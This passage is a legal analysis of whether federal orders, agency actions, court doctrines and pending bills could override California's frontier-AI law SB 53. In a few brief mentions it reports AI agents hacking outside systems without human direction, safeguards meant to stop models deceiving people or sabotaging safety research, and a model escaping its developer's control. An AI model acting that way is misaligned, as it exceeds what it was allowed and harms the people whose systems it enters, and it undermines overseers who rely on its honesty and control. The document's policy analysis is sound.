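Advocacy groups have meanwhile sued to place more restraints on developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other groups in November, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of violating a California law that applies to businesses generally. It cites incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems without human direction. Even if a court struck down SB 53, companies could still face suits like this one.

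### The Commerce Department's list

The Commerce Department's list would rest on a statute that lets the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, advise the president on communications policy. The list is only advice and cannot suspend a state law, but the broadband condition and the FCC proceeding both depend on it.

SB 53 could easily end up on the Commerce Department's list of onerous state AI laws. The order requires Commerce to identify, at a minimum, laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may violate the Constitution by forcing developers to disclose or report information. SB 53 is a disclosure and reporting law, so Commerce would only have to assert that it raises a First Amendment problem. Commerce would have more trouble explaining why a law aimed mainly at a handful of very large companies is among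 the most onerous in the country.

Commerce does not appear to have published the list in March 2026, despite claims on some online reference pages that it did and that the list named SB 53. On 6 March NTIA postponed its guidance on which states might be ineligible for money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026), and in late June WLF was still describing the list as overdue. In September NTIA was still putting off the broadband guidance that depends on the list, which suggests that Commerce had not finished it.

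### Broadband money and other grants

The Markup put California's potential loss at $1.8 billion, which is roughly its whole BEAD allocation. The order threatens much less than that. It would make states with listed laws ineligible only for "non-deployment funds", the money left over once a state has paid to connect homes and businesses. NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal* (2026) for California gives the figures:

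- total allocation: $1,864 million
- cost of connecting 270,571 locations: $1,415 million
- left over: $449 million, or 24 percent of the total

The $449 million is therefore the most that California could lose under this section, and the sum may shrink. On 3 September NTIA announced that it would spend part of the roughly $21 billion left over nationally on another round of connections. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reports that the agency left all other uses to later guidance. Neenan reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) that this guidance was not coming right away. The delay holds up money for every state, including those with no AI laws, and some Republicans in Congress have complained about it.

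Commerce would also have to defend the condition in court. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court held that conditions on federal grants must be clear and must relate to the purpose of the program. An agency also cannot impose a condition that Congress did not authorize, and the 2021 law that created BEAD contains nothing about state AI laws. The order directs Commerce to explain how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband networks, apparently to address these objections. That would be hard to explain for SB 53, because whether OpenAI publishes a safety framework has no obvious effect on whether rural homes get fiber.

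On 3 November 2026, California accepted the $1.4 billion for connections while disputing the terms. These forbid the state to enforce its net neutrality law, which requires internet providers to treat all websites alike, or rules that affect broadband prices (Johnson, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, 2026). The terms date from November 2025, before the executive order, and the dispute is not about AI. The state's utilities commission wrote to Commerce that the terms were vague and did not override state law. The Trump administration gave the letter little weight, Neenan reported in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026). If the administration attached an AI condition to the remaining $449 million, California could again accept the money while disputing the condition, or it could turn the money down.

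Section 5(b) covers other federal grants. It asks every agency to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that have no conflicting AI law, or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce such a law while the grant lasts. This agreement is the only part of the order that could stop enforcement of SB 53 without a court ruling or a new federal rule. But California would have to sign it, and each agency would need authority from its own grant statute to require it. If California refused, it would lose the grant but could still enforce SB 53.

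### Federal disclosure rules and truthful outputs

Section 6 of the order comes closest to SB 53's subject. It directs the chairman of the FCC, which regulates telephone, broadcasting and other communications, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. A valid standard could displace SB 53's requirements for published frameworks, model reports and incident reports, though probably not its whistleblower protections.

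It is doubtful that such a standard would be valid. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency cannot preempt state law unless Congress has given it power to act. Congress has given the FCC power over communication by wire and radio, but that power does not cover every business that reaches its users over a network. The FCC does not regulate banks, for example, even though they have websites. California has defeated a similar argument before. After the FCC gave up most of its authority over broadband providers in 2017, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, let the state enforce its net neutrality law in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022).

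The proceeding would also be slow. If Commerce published its list on 1 January 2027, the FCC would have until 1 April to begin. It would then have to take public comments, write a rule and defend it in court, and SB 53 would remain in force in the meantime.

Section 7 poses even less of a threat. It directs the FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to issue a policy statement explaining when federal law preempts state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs. The theory is that a state that requires a model to give false answers is forcing its developer to deceive customers. That theory might apply to Colorado's law if the law had that effect, but SB 53 regulates what companies publish and report, not their models' answers to users. An FTC policy statement also doesn't bind courts.

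### The burden on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. The signed order includes the complaint that some state AI laws reach "beyond State borders". A challenger could argue that SB 53 does this, since a company has only one safety framework, and writing it to satisfy California affects what the company does in Texas.

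The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, though almost all the pigs lived in other states. Producers argued that a state may not in effect control how businesses operate elsewhere. All nine justices rejected this as a general rule.

The Supreme Court left in place a weaker test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a judge can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The pork producers lost under this test too, but only by 5 votes to 4, and five justices thought they had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, ruled against them because she did not think a judge could weigh dollars against Californians' moral objection to cruelty. SB 53 is meant to prevent deaths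 and property damage, which a judge might find easier to compare with costs, so a challenger could have an opening that the pork producers lacked.

California's best answer is that SB 53 costs companies little, because it makes frontier developers write documents that most of them were already writing, whereas pork producers had to rebuild barns. The Act is also hard to present as protectionism, since it treats Californian and outside companies alike and many of the companies it covers are Californian.

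The state's position is weaker against developers with no ties to California. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the model it trains, without requiring any connection to the state. A company that trained its model in Texas and kept it out of California could argue that the state had no authority to regulate it. A court could agree and still let California apply the Act to every developer that does business there.

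### Compelled speech

The more serious constitutional threat is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. How strictly a court reviews a disclosure law depends on the kind of speech the law requires. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement reasonably serves a legitimate interest and is not too burdensome. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that the law directly advances an important interest. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.

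The Ninth Circuit has twice applied strict scrutiny to California technology laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement that online businesses write reports, available to the state, assessing whether their services might expose children to harmful content. In both cases the judges objected that California was making companies give opinions on controversial questions.

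A challenger would describe SB 53 in the same terms. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of the risk that AI could kill more than 50 people in one incident, and whether that could happen is controversial. The challenger could add that the Act also concerns speech because some of the dangers it covers involve what a model tells its users, such as instructions for making a weapon.

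California can reply that SB 53 doesn't prescribe an opinion. A developer can write that it considers the risk negligible, as long as it explains how it reached that view and doesn't mislead anyone. The *NetChoice* opinion also helps the state. The judges suggested that it might be acceptable to require companies to measure and report other kinds of risk from their services, and that the problem was making them judge which speech was bad for children. A chemical attack or a model that escapes its developer's control is a physical danger, closer to a defective car than to an offensive post. If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, California could argue that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest and that requiring disclosure restricts companies less than licensing their models would.

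Some of SB 53's duties are more vulnerable to legal challenge than others. An incident report mostly states what happened, while a risk assessment involves prediction and judgment. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The ruling may bear on SB 53, though the comparison is imperfect because indirect emissions are a quantity rather than an opinion. It is a bad sign for SB 53's published risk assessments and a fairly good one for its incident reports.

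### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The court may soon address AI disclosure directly. AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued over the law on 29 December 2025, 18 days after Trump signed the order. In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) calls the law modest on its face but sees the suit as a preview of further constitutional arguments.

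xAI argues that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. It told the trial court that enforcement would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). The judge refused in early March 2026 to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

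In xAI's lawsuit against California, the level of scrutiny the court applies matters more to SB 53 than who wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the trial judge used intermediate scrutiny, while xAI wants strict scrutiny and California wants the most lenient test. A broad ruling for xAI on free speech could endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, while a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would do them less harm. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California in the case, told Transformer that xAI's chances were "probably pretty low".

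SB 53 is easier to defend than AB 2013 on trade secrets, because it lets companies redact them from what they publish, but it may be harder to defend on free speech. A list of data sources is plainly factual, and California defends AB 2013 partly as information for people choosing a product, which is close to the kind of disclosure at issue in *Zauderer*. That argument is weaker for SB 53, because few customers choose a chatbot based on its developer's plan for preventing a biological attack. California could therefore win the AB 2013 appeal under the lenient *Zauderer* test and still face a stricter one over SB 53's risk assessments. If xAI wins that appeal broadly, the ruling will bind federal trial judges in California, but SB 53 will stay in force until someone successfully challenges it in court.

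## Whether a federal law would replace SB 53 or leave it standing

Congress can override SB 53 far more easily than the president can, because a valid federal statute displaces conflicting state law. A new AI statute's effect on SB 53 would depend mainly on whether Congress set a minimum standard that states could exceed or a maximum.

A federal law can set a minimum, which leaves stricter state rules in force, or a maximum, which bars states from requiring more. The federal minimum wage, for example, is $7.25 an hour, and California requires employers to pay more than twice that. The Federal Meat Inspection Act, by contrast, bars states from adding to federal rules on how slaughterhouses operate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), a unanimous Supreme Court used it to block a California law on pigs too weak to walk. California's later ban on pork from cramped pens survived because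 its challengers had no federal statute to rely on, only the Constitution's commerce clause.

Congress could set a federal maximum stricter than SB 53 by imposing heavier duties and forbidding California to add to them. Most of the 2026 proposals combine new federal duties with limits on state power, but the balance between the two varies widely.

### What SB 53 provides for

California wrote SB 53 to work alongside a federal minimum. A developer can meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the Office of Emergency Services has recognized as at least equivalent, even if that standard doesn't require a report to California. A large developer would still have to meet the state's requirements for a safety framework, model reports and summaries of risk from internal use.

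SB 53 has no defense against a federal law that caps what states can require. Its preemption clause only repeats what the Supremacy Clause already requires. The words "to the extent" in the preemption clause help California a little, because a judge can remove the duties that conflict with federal law and leave the others in force. The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

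### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for Congress. The central one, quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, is that a single light federal standard should replace any state AI law that creates "undue burdens". States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and would still decide how their own agencies use AI.

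California could argue that SB 53 is not an undue burden, since it costs large developers little. But the White House also wanted to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. SB 53 is almost entirely about developers, so a federal bill that followed this advice would probably displace it.

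The White House AI framework created no federal duties to replace those in SB 53. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) explains that the framework did not change existing law. Only Congress could put it into effect. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that technology companies and venture capitalists praised the framework, while lawmakers in states with leading AI laws criticized it.

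### The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026

*The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, included statutory wording that would bar states from establishing, continuing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. The draft would exempt laws of general applicability, remedies under common law (law built up through judges' decisions), and rules about what happens once a model is available for use.

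*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, said the draft would "federalize" SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws but preempt AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is challenging. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft itself made no such distinction. Under the draft, California would have stopped enforcing SB 53, but its attorney general could have enforced similar federal duties instead.

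The draft exempted state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, so California might have kept SB 53's requirement for a report when a developer releases a new model. The safety framework would have been harder to keep, because much of it concerns decisions a company makes before release.

The federal duties went further than California's. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" every six months to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Violations could cost $1 million a day. The draft protected contractors as well as employees who reported wrongdoing, and entitled those who suffered retaliation to double back pay.

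The framework and audit duties would also have expired after three years. The first audit was due a year after enactment, so a developer might have gone through only four or five audits before the requirement lapsed. SB 53 would presumably have become enforceable again then, because the draft did not repeal it.

LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing minimum into a maximum and stop states from responding to new harms. The three-year limit addresses only part of Carson's objection, because states still could not have responded during those three years. The sponsors released the draft to gather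 comments before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Its preemption is narrower than the June draft's but has no expiry date. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. SB 53 consists mostly of disclosure and incident-reporting requirements. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the clause is aimed at SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts.

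California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not "new," or that a duty is not new if the federal act also imposes it. In the state's favor, the FRONTIER Act does not repeat the June draft's phrase barring states from continuing existing laws. But the bill forbids states to "enforce" the laws it covers as well as adopt them, which would be odd if it were meant to spare every existing law. The sponsors' summary also counts against California, although many judges give such documents little weight.

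| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Minimum contents | Ten topics; the company sets its own standards | Nine topics, plus minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department |
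| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable even if nobody is hurt |
| Outside checks | None required | Yearly audit; continuing assessment for the very largest developers |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | Emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce |
| False statements | Any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Knowing falsehoods in model reports |
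| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Maximum ordinary penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |

The federal bill is stricter on most of these points. Unlike California, which has no comparable power, the federal government could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable 90-day periods. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

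The two laws would cover slightly different companies. A developer with $200 million in annual revenue that has spent $3 billion on AI over three years would need a framework under the federal bill but not under SB 53. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $800 million on AI over three years would need a framework only under SB 53, and would no longer need one if federal law displaced SB 53. The Commerce Department could raise the federal thresholds but not lower them.

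California would probably keep its whistleblower rules, which fall outside the three areas, and they would matter more. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Any member of the public could confidentially report a safety *incident* to the Commerce Department, but the bill would not protect an employee who did so from being fired.

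Timing is a more serious problem. Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027. Preemption would begin that day, because the bill does not delay it. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August to open its channel for incident reports, and existing large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their frameworks. If the bill displaced SB 53, for up to a year neither law would require a company to follow its published safety plan. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

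California's attorney general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers under the federal act. But the state could not sue a company over a violation that the US Attorney General was already pursuing, and a later federal suit would pause the state's case. An administration that wanted to help a developer could therefore take over the case and settle it for a small penalty.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

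### The Senate draft and the November proposals

In September, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a Senate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court.

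The draft would override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text. Its effect on SB 53 would depend on details such as whether it displaced only state safety standards or disclosure rules as well. The duty to prevent catastrophes would be more demanding than anything in SB 53, which lets companies set their own level of safety. But if the federal law displaced the state's disclosure rules and did not itself require public frameworks, outsiders would lose much of the information they now use to judge whether companies meet their own standards.

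Two later proposals, Trahan's revisions to her own proposal and an outline of a SAFE AI Act dated 19 November 2026, would keep stricter state rules and so leave SB 53 standing. Developers would then have to meet both federal and Californian requirements. If the federal reporting rule resembled the one in the FRONTIER Act, California could designate it as equivalent, and one report to Washington within 72 hours would meet both reporting duties. How far stricter state rules would survive depends on the exact wording of the preemption clause, which cannot be known from an outline.

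### Two cases against OpenAI

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping safeguards the framework required at that level, which were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied with SB 53.

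OpenAI said it needed the extra safeguards only if a high-risk model could also operate independently for long periods, and that its tests had not found that ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed its plan. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

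This allegation depends on SB 53. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its safety framework was breaking a voluntary promise, and the state would have had to show something more, such as that the promise had misled consumers. The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to follow their frameworks. Its daily penalties could reach $30 million for a 30-day violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if California counted it as a single violation. But the bill does not preserve state cases over past conduct, so if Congress passed it, OpenAI could argue that California could no longer act on the February release.

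California Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI is less exposed to a federal override. He filed it on 15 November 2026, four months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face hack. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit pleads public nuisance, a long-established claim against conduct that threatens a community's health or safety. Californian cities and counties have used it against companies that promoted lead paint.

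The June draft would have allowed that claim, because nuisance law is not specific to AI. The FRONTIER Act also exempts general laws that don't target AI developers, but it omits the June draft's explicit protection for common-law remedies. If Bonta won and asked a judge to make OpenAI hire auditors or publish test results, the company could argue that the order imposed a new obligation in one of the three areas reserved for federal law. A demand for money would be less open to that argument. A claim under SB 53 would not qualify for the exemption.

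Nuisance law cannot fully replace SB 53. In a nuisance case, the state has to prove a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public, which is usually easier after an accident. Under SB 53, it has to prove only that a company failed to publish or report required information, or failed to do what it had promised, so it can act before anyone is hurt.

### What the midterms change

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and will take over in January, when Cruz and Guthrie will lose the committee chairmanships that let them decide which AI bills advance. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Before then, the annual defense bill is the most obvious vehicle for preemption, as it was in 2025, but it would again need Democratic votes in the Senate.

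A Democratic majority still cannot enact a federal minimum alone, because Trump can veto it and an override would take two-thirds of both chambers. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies. This suggests that Trump would want preemption in return for signing, though it falls well short of a veto threat.

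Some Democrats might accept that trade. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Scott Peters, a California Democrat, welcoming uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but wanted one that could pass and get the president's signature. Klobuchar was negotiating a Senate bill that would override state laws. They can support preemption without sharing the 2025 moratorium's aims, because their bills would replace state duties with federal ones.

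If the two parties cannot agree, SB 53 stays in force, because California needs no new federal law to keep enforcing it. Anyone who wants a federal maximum has to get a bill passed by a Democratic Congress and signed by Trump.
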